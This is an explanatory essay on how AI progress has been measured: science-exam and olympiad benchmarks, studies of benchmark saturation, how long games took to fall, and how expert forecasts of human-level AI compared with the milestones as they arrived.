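Exams are a harder kind of reading test because the question rarely contains the answer. In 2016, 780 teams entered a competition to build programs that could answer American eighth-grade science questions, and the best scored 59 percent. Three years later, Peter Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI announced that their system, Aristo, had scored more than 90 percent on an eighth-grade exam from New York and more than 83 percent on a twelfth-grade one. Aristo combined several methods, but most of the late improvement came from language models such as BERT, which had also produced the jumps on GLUE and SQuAD.

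Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. A year earlier, Russell had proposed that a machine should read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing its derivations. He was right to rule out multiple choice, because the wrong options may contain giveaways, as the hypotheses did in the work on inference.

Language models soon took exams that required them to show their working. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American students take for college credit and which gives half its marks for written answers. But it got only 36 of 60 questions right on the first round of the US chemistry olympiad. ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 questions published in Nature Chemistry in 2025, compared models with working chemists. The best models outscored the best chemists on average, but they failed at some basic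 tasks and were often confident when they were wrong.

By early 2026, models could solve chemistry olympiad problems, which are among the hardest set for school students. In February, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard on the written part of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. An earlier project, ChemO, had built a benchmark from the same olympiad, and its best combination of models scored 93.6 out of 100. The project changed some problems that ask students to draw molecules, because a program can't easily mark drawings, and it gave this system extra help in reading the diagrams. Even so, the problems are long and require combining several principles, and contestants must normally show their calculations to get full marks.

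Models have therefore largely met Russell's demand for real problems with derivations. A new olympiad exam also reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answers. But it can't show whether a model could have learned chemistry from a textbook, because the training data already covered the subject.

The closest thing to his test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in Indonesia, and almost no presence on the web. In 2024, Google put a linguist's grammar of Kalamang into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a word list and some translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It couldn't have done this from its training, so it had evidently learned something new from a book.

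Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested which parts of the book had helped. They separated the grammar's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples, and very little from the explanations a human student would read to learn how the language works. Both studies used models from 2024, and later ones may get more out of the explanations. But the book was useful to the 2024 models mainly as a collection of solved cases, much like the examples Brown's team had put in GPT-3's prompt. A chemistry student who learned this way could solve problems like the ones in the book but would struggle with problems that required the explanations.

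## How long benchmarks last: studies that pool many tests

Machines passed the human score on SuperGLUE 19 months after its release, but they took more than twenty years to transcribe telephone calls as well as professionals. This apparent tenfold acceleration rests on two famous tests that may not be typical, so several groups of researchers have compared many benchmarks at once. They mostly find that recent benchmarks become too easy to be useful within a year or two. How far this shows that AI has sped up depends on how people build, choose and score the tests.

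### Famous tests on one scale

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the best-known graph of this kind. To compare tests with different units, they rescaled the results so that the first system got −1 and people got 0. Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, a 2023 update, gives the formula:

scaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On GLUE this was 70.0, and people scored 87.1, so BERT's 80.5 becomes −6.6 / 17.1, or about −0.39, which means BERT had closed about three-fifths of the gap between the starting score and the human score. A weaker starting system would make the line steeper but wouldn't change the date when it crosses zero.

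Kiela and colleagues wrote that machines used to take decades to pass people on a benchmark and now routinely take just a few years. The claim about recent benchmarks is better supported than the claim about older ones. Of the older tests on the graph, only telephone speech took as long as two decades. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, came out in 1998, and the best programs came very close to an estimated human error rate of 0.2 percent around 2013. ImageNet took about five years. The reading tests took 15 to 19 months if SQuAD is scored by exact match.

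Machines took a few months longer to pass the human average on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. But Google's T5 model came within a point of the human score only five months after SuperGLUE's release, so whether SuperGLUE fell even faster than GLUE, as Contextual AI says, depends on whether coming that close counts.

The 2023 update added harder tests for language models, and their curves were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE. One reason is that researchers had begun to test models with few or no examples instead of fine-tuning them for each task.

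Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the figures on a scale from −100 to 0 and labels each test with a skill, so GLUE appears as "Language understanding". In 2019, machines overtook the average of some online workers on GLUE's nine short tasks, but a reader could easily conclude from the label that they had overtaken people at understanding language. Kiela's team thought that human-like language ability was still far off.

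### Thousands of benchmarks

A graph of famous tests favors those that machines have mastered, partly because being mastered helped make them famous. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much broader set of 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language, taken from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only 51 percent of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

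To compare the shapes of the curves, the team needed at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. Just 654 benchmarks, about one in six, had them. Some had several scoring rules, which made 1,079 curves in all:

- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose early and then flattened.
- 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

More than a fifth of the curves therefore had a late burst that nobody could have predicted by extending the flat part. The sample leaves out neglected tests, and the full-year requirement also excluded any test that machines finished within months.

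A flat curve is hard to interpret. Systems may have reached the ceiling, methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have moved on to something else. Ott and colleagues had no reliable ceiling for most tests, so they measured each new record against the test's own history:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

On this scale every test ends at 100 percent, whether the best system got 60 or 99 percent of the answers right. The study is good evidence about how progress is spread over time, but it can't show how many tests machines have solved.

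### What counts as saturated

Akhtar and colleagues, who define saturation by whether a test still separates the best systems, applied their definition to 60 text benchmarks and found 29 saturated. Their index is

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (highest score − fifth-highest score) / chance variation

An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

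Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth scores 88. By the usual formula, chance variation in the difference is about 1.3 points, so R is 3 and the index is almost zero, meaning the test separates these models very well. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, here about 32, to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. Chance variation then rises to 7.5 points and the index to 0.75, so the test counts as saturated.

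To check how much this choice mattered, the team also applied the usual formula. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighboring category. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore rough.

About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a gap that could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to help, but only four benchmarks did this. Tests written by experts were less likely to be saturated than others of similar age.

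Deveci and Ataman used a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as solved once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had scored 80 percent. By August 2025, models had reached that score on 27 of the 52 benchmarks in the companies' reports. Of the 25 still unsolved, 15 dated from 2025, 8 dated from 2024, and 2 were older video tests.

Deveci and Ataman's fixed threshold of 80 percent can be well above human level or well below it, depending on the test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts scored 65 percent and the best model at the time scored 39. Models overtook the experts in roughly a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent in December 2024 on a subset of the best-checked questions, which also put GPQA past the 80 percent threshold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and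 Fall of G in AGI*, treats a test as saturated above 90 percent, and models took about two years to get there. On SuperGLUE, where people score 89.8 percent, a system can pass 80 percent and still be far behind them.

In robotics, the definition has nothing to do with people. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, combined 395,092 trials of 44 robot-control programs on four simulated benchmarks. They rated programs and tasks on one scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players:

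odds of success = 10^((program's rating − task's rating) / 400)

A program has even odds of succeeding at a task with the same rating, and a lead of 400 points raises the odds to ten to one, or 91 percent success. A benchmark is saturated when the best program has at least even odds of success on each of 90 percent of the tasks. Benchmarks that were hard when they came out lasted between 7 and 21 months. By November 2026 only the newest, RoboDojo, was still unsaturated, and Yang and colleagues expect it to last until about September 2027.

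Yang's definition of saturation is lenient. The best program averaged 76 percent on the version of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark that randomizes the scenes, so this version is saturated by Yang's definition but unsolved by Deveci and Ataman's. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12 percent.

### Games that took decades

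AI Impacts instead measured how many years programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. These periods are much longer than the lifespan of a benchmark.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that chess programs took 49 years to go from about beginner strength in 1957 to a rating above every human's in 2006. The span would be 40 years if it ended with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find.

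AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts (checkers), according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The last step came in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title without having beaten him. Go took more than 30 years, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

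AI took about 20 years to cross the human range in the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. Many observers objected that it had won by controlling the game faster and more precisely than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019) considers them mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Ten months after the match, Fortune reported in *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8 percent of players.

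| Task | Start | Human level | Time | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner strength | 2006 | 49 years | Highest-rated player |
| Draughts | About 1956, beginner strength | 1994 | 38 years | World champion |
| Go | By 1987, beginner strength | 2017 | 30 years or more | Top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner strength | 2018 | 20 years | One strong professional |
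| Telephone speech | 1995, early recorded score | 2016 | 21 years | Routine transcription |
| Handwritten digits | 1998, benchmark released | About 2013 | 15 years | Estimated error of 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 2010, first contest | 2015 | 5 years | One trained annotator |
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016, benchmark released | January 2018 | 19 months | Online workers |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019, benchmark released | December 2020 | 19 months | Online workers |

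The times get much shorter down the table, but the starting points and baselines also change. The count for a game begins when programs first play like a beginner, but for a reading test it begins when the test is released. Researchers may already have worked on the problem for decades by then. In 1999, Lynette Hirschman and colleagues built Deep Read, a program that answered questions about children's stories. It found the right sentence 30 to 40 percent of the time. If the count starts with Deep Read, machines took about 19 years to match people at answering questions about a text, nearly as long as they took with StarCraft.

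The human baseline was also far higher for the games, since draughts programs had to match the world champion, while reading systems only had to match online workers. If the baseline had been a beginner, draughts would have taken only about five years from the first working program, and the first complete chess program may already have been good enough. Online workers are experienced readers, though, so they aren't really equivalent to chess beginners. Larger collections of human scores show the same pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that people without special skills have mostly taken tests that people find easy. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* tries to make such baselines comparable by placing people with different levels of expertise on the same scale as the models.

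Programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina took around ten years to reach the level of experts, even though they started just below it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

### Whether progress has really sped up

How long a test lasts depends on two things:

lifetime = distance from the best system to the finishing line / speed of progress

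Test designers choose how far beyond current systems to set a benchmark. Meta AI's *Dynabench*, an announcement of Kiela's project, advises making a new benchmark neither so easy that it soon becomes outdated nor so hard that every system fails. SuperGLUE's designers deliberately looked for tasks just beyond BERT. Nobody had chosen telephone calls as a test for that reason, and the early systems were very far from human accuracy on them. If designers now set targets closer to what the best systems can do, benchmarks will become outdated sooner even when progress is no faster.

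The robot study can separate the two because it rates tasks and programs on the same scale. Its tests got harder by about 370 points a year, roughly twice as fast as the average program improved. The best program gained about 70 points a year until June 2026 and about 730 a year afterwards. At the faster pace, it would close the remaining gap of roughly 650 points on RoboDojo in about eleven months, compared with about nine years at the slower pace. So progress in robotics does seem to have sped up, although the evidence for the faster pace covers less than half a year.

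Leaving out tests that machines haven't yet passed causes another bias. If half of all tests in every period took one year to pass and half took ten, the average time for tests passed by 2023 would be 5.5 years for those released in 2000 but one year for those released in 2020, because machines wouldn't yet have passed the slow ones from 2020. Progress would appear to have sped up when nothing had changed. This bias can't explain much of Deveci and Ataman's result, since models had passed all but two of the tests from before 2024. But the companies decide which tests to report, and they have little reason to adopt one on which their models make no progress.

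Ott and colleagues found that attention is very uneven in research generally. The most popular tenth of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. A benchmark that hundreds of teams are working on will probably be beaten sooner than an equally hard one that only its creators use, and it is more likely to appear on a graph.

Contests written for people avoid some of these problems. The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad write new problems every year and don't adjust them to the ability of current AI. Margondai and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, with days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. In July 2026, according to AFP, systems from Huawei and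 Xiaohongshu got full marks. That improvement can't be explained by designers choosing problems just beyond the ability of current AI. Across the expert baselines they reviewed, Margondai and colleagues find that models typically went from well below the experts to their level or above in one to two years, though they warn that developers reported most of these results about their own models.

The best reason to think that something has changed is that one system can now pass many tests. Krakauer compared the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. On eight benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.82. On a set of five benchmarks, a single number for each model accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The comparable figure for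 human intelligence tests is usually 40 to 60 percent. Part of the overlap between benchmarks arises because newer models are better at everything. Among the few models he could compare after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, a single number accounted for only 64 percent of the variation on a similar set of tests, so abilities may be starting to diverge.

Language models now do well even on tests meant for other kinds of systems. GPT-6 Astra came sixth of 44 in Yang's ranking without any training on robots. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 percent on RoboDojo, compared with 42 percent for the top program in that ranking.

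Because of this generality, the number of saturated benchmarks is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. If scores rise together, thirty benchmarks that saturate in the same year may all reflect one advance. But a single advance can now saturate many benchmarks, which is a large change from 2015, when each trained network was limited to its own task.

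## What experts forecast and when the milestones arrived

Benchmark records show when machines passed a test, but not what researchers had expected to follow. Some researchers wrote down dated forecasts, and comparing these with events shows which milestones came as a surprise and whether experts took them as a sign that human-level AI was near.

### Karnofsky's forecast of 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky made a forecast about transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system wouldn't need every human ability. For example, it might qualify by doing all the work scientists would do to develop one world-changing technology.

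Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. The list didn't seem especially long to him, and he thought many of the problems might have overlapping solutions. He saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would let machines surpass people in many intellectual fields.

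Unsupervised learning was his example of what could go wrong. He wrote that it might prove so difficult that it caused "a dramatic slowdown in progress in the near future", though he saw no reason to be confident that this would happen. Overall, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more.

The slowdown didn't happen, since networks were learning a great deal from unlabelled text by 2020. Karnofsky had also asked whether each intellectual skill would need its own method or a few general methods would cover many skills. The evidence since then strongly favors general methods, because pretraining and post-training improved translation, programming and mathematics in the same systems. It's less clear that there were only a few problems to solve. The leading models still lack a good way to keep learning on the job, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers might have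 missed many problems.

Nobody can score the 10 percent forecast yet because its deadline is ten years away. If the deadline passes without transformative AI, that will be weak evidence against the forecast. He treated unsupervised learning only as an enabling milestone. Failure to reach it would have delayed transformative AI, but he didn't argue that reaching it would show that transformative AI was close.

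### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led three large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the first, her team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about four times as many as the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results of all three.

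Grace's team asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when narrower milestones would become feasible. A narrow milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year of deciding to try. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

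The 2016 survey had 32 narrow milestones, and between 24 and 52 people gave dates for each. These are the ones that involve language, speech or translation:

| Milestone | Date expected in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | Met by February 2023 |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Disputed |
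| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Met by 2025 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Disputed |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | Disputed |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Met by March 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | Met by February 2023 |
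| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | Met by February 2023 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text, as well as experts | 2033 | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 2049 | Unmet in February 2023 |

The verdicts for February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who judged all 32 milestones. He counted translation as unmet, but in the 2025 WMT contest Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten language pairs. The human translators were better than untrained bilinguals. He also counted the essay milestone as unmet. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

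Levermore counted transcription as met, but that is open to challenge because a system can match people on average and still do worse with some accents, as Koenecke and colleagues found with 2020 systems. For reading aloud, Nadine Lavan and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary listeners took cloned voices for human 58 percent of the time and real voices 62 percent. The milestone requires fooling an expert, which is harder. Banks use voice bots, but in August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to one. The closest test of translating an unknown language is the Kalamang experiment, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from a whole grammar book and matched one learner, not a team of experts.

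To score the forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecasters gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to come 1.5 times as fast.

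The researchers had evidently judged the overall pace well, but their score is weaker evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a probability of 31 percent, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore rounded probabilities down, which may have made the researchers' score somewhat worse than it should have been. He found that AI had progressed faster than they predicted in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

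### How the wording changed the dates

To forecast human-level AI, some respondents to the surveys estimated when machines would be able to do all tasks, and others estimated when machines would be able to take over all occupations.

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
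| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for machines doing all occupations are about 70 to 100 years later than those for all tasks, even though every occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before answering the question about all occupations, which may have made full automation seem harder.

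Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the same effect in the first survey, where the median chance given for 40 years out was 50 percent in one version of the question and 30 percent in the other.

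Forecasts also depend on how a survey defines the milestone. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and got a median date of about 2040 to 2050. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply. The later date in 2016 therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. Because wording affects the answers so much, only surveys with the same wording can show whether opinion has changed.

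### Forecasts based on trends

Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, extrapolated from benchmark results and concluded that human-level AI had a reasonably high probability within 5 to 10 years. He estimated that networks already worked at about human level on the tasks handled by 70 percent of the brain's cortex, such as recognizing objects and speech. Machines had taken less than three years to go from AlexNet to human level on ImageNet, so he expected the remaining tasks, including complex reasoning and language, to take about as long. He also wrote that researchers already had powerful unsupervised learning.

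The ten years Shakirov had forecast for human-level AI ran out in 2026, when a panel of experts still expected it to be decades away. He had treated a human-level score on ImageNet as human-level vision, although programs that did well on it still failed to recognize objects seen from odd angles. His argument about language was much better. He predicted that a chatbot good enough at predicting words would write coherent stories and answer with common sense, and he thought this might happen the same year he made the prediction. The GPT models later did roughly what he described.

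Irpan changed his forecast for AGI partly because of unsupervised learning. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. Irpan (2024) revised the forecast again.

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2015 he had expected the need for labelled data to hold the field back. By his estimate, a model ten times as large needs 4 to 50 times as much data, and labelling all of it by hand would become impossible. Learning from unlabelled text removed this obstacle. He also gave more weight to better tools and computing power, and admitted that the exact years were a gut feeling.

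By 2024, Irpan had also seen that a model trained to predict text could learn to follow instructions fairly easily, which he had expected to be very hard. He thought the success of unsupervised learning made an early arrival of AGI more likely, so he moved up the date by which he gave it a 10 percent chance, but he left his other dates unchanged. If larger models kept getting better, he thought AGI could come soon, but if scaling stopped working, researchers would need new ideas and a long time to find them.

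Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky, tried a more systematic approach in 2021 by paying professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, by June 2022. It scored 50.3 percent, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored 67.5. But progress was slower than they predicted on recognizing images altered to fool a program.

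Grace's respondents had also expected mathematics to take a long time. In 2016, they thought AI would not match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, until around 2050. By July 2026, according to AFP, AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a different contest that also requires original proofs. In 2023, respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 forecast also covers substantial help to human mathematicians.

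AI probably progressed rapidly on contest problems partly because programs can check many mathematical answers and so reward a model automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasters who had ranked tasks by how hard they are for people would have had no reason to expect this pattern.

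### Whether the date for human-level AI moved

Between the surveys of 2016 and 2022, machines passed the human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and GPT-3 learned dozens of tasks from unlabelled text. The expected date for human-level AI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a similar result from a survey in late 2019, in which researchers also gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060. They expected several near-term milestones sooner than before, but not human-level AI, which suggests that they didn't see the two as closely linked.

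There is another possible explanation. Even a good diagnostic sign should hardly change a forecast if it arrives when expected. By Bayes' rule,

P(near | passed) = P(near) × P(passed | near) / P(passed)

where "near" means that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and "passed" means that machines have passed some reading test by now. Suppose a researcher gives "near" a 20 percent chance and is sure that, if it is true, machines will have passed the test. If she had given the test even odds, seeing machines pass it should raise her 20 percent to 40. If she had thought a pass 90 percent likely anyway, it should raise her 20 percent only to about 22. Since the milestones of the 2016 survey arrived at about the expected overall rate, researchers may have had little reason to change their minds.

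Those milestones did not include exact scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE. AI progressed faster than researchers had predicted in writing. If they had considered language a strong sign of human-level AI, their forecast date for it should probably have moved by more than a year.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the months between them. The expected dates for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, so progress on individual tasks doesn't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that researchers could now try a single system that did many of these tasks, but this is a guess, because respondents weren't asked for their reasons. The larger sample probably wasn't the cause, because Grace and colleagues found that including more conferences had no notable effect on opinion.

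### Forecasts in 2026

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

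These dates sound earlier than they are, because they leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' figures imply a probability of about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, since the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly.

The panel's short-term forecasts were already looking cautious. The median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

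Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. Automated programming is a narrower target than the panel's AGI, which explains part of the gap between 2028 and 2050.

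Forecasts differ even when forecasters use the same definition. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, three experienced forecasters estimated when AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. All three knew that machines could learn from unlabelled text and converse fluently, so these milestones alone weren't enough to determine how much time remained. They disagreed about what was still missing and how long it would take.

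### Moving goalposts

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Many people who think human-level AI is near similarly complain that critics propose a test and then, when a machine passes it, decide that it never measured intelligence. The critics reply that passing revealed a flaw in the test. Both have happened, so it helps to look at when each objection was made and on what evidence.

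Critics raised several objections to the reading tests before machines beat the human score, so those who repeated them afterwards weren't changing the standard after machines had met it. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that one irrelevant sentence could mislead the leading systems, months before companies announced that machines read better than people. Hofstadter warned in 2011 that a contest based on Winograd schemas would attract narrow tricks.

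In 2012, the designers of the Winograd schemas treated success on them as a sign of thinking. After systems reached 90 percent, two of the designers concluded that this didn't even show common sense. Their conclusion was reasonable because those systems had been trained on similar problems. But that reason doesn't apply to a general model that solves the schemas without such training, so dismissing its result requires a different objection.

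Definitions of human-level AI have also become stricter. The 2016 survey set a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom had, partly because AI Impacts feared that people had read the old definition as less demanding than intended. The 2026 panel's definition requires a machine to outperform professionals in the top tenth, although it excludes physical work. A forecast date that stays in the 2050s under stricter definitions could therefore hide a good deal of progress.

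That can't explain why the forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, because Grace's team kept the same definition. Researchers gave almost the same date after machines had passed the best-known language tests, so most of them had apparently never treated those tests as a sign that human-level AI was near. Some researchers may well have changed their standards afterwards, but the surveys don't show that the field as a whole did.

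Precise wording doesn't fully prevent the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a machine qualifies. The 2026 panel's forecast depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not on whether it does. If panelists become harder to impress as machines improve, they could delay the date of AGI even if the definition stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute had a related difficulty earlier. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised a report after readers pointed out an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgment.
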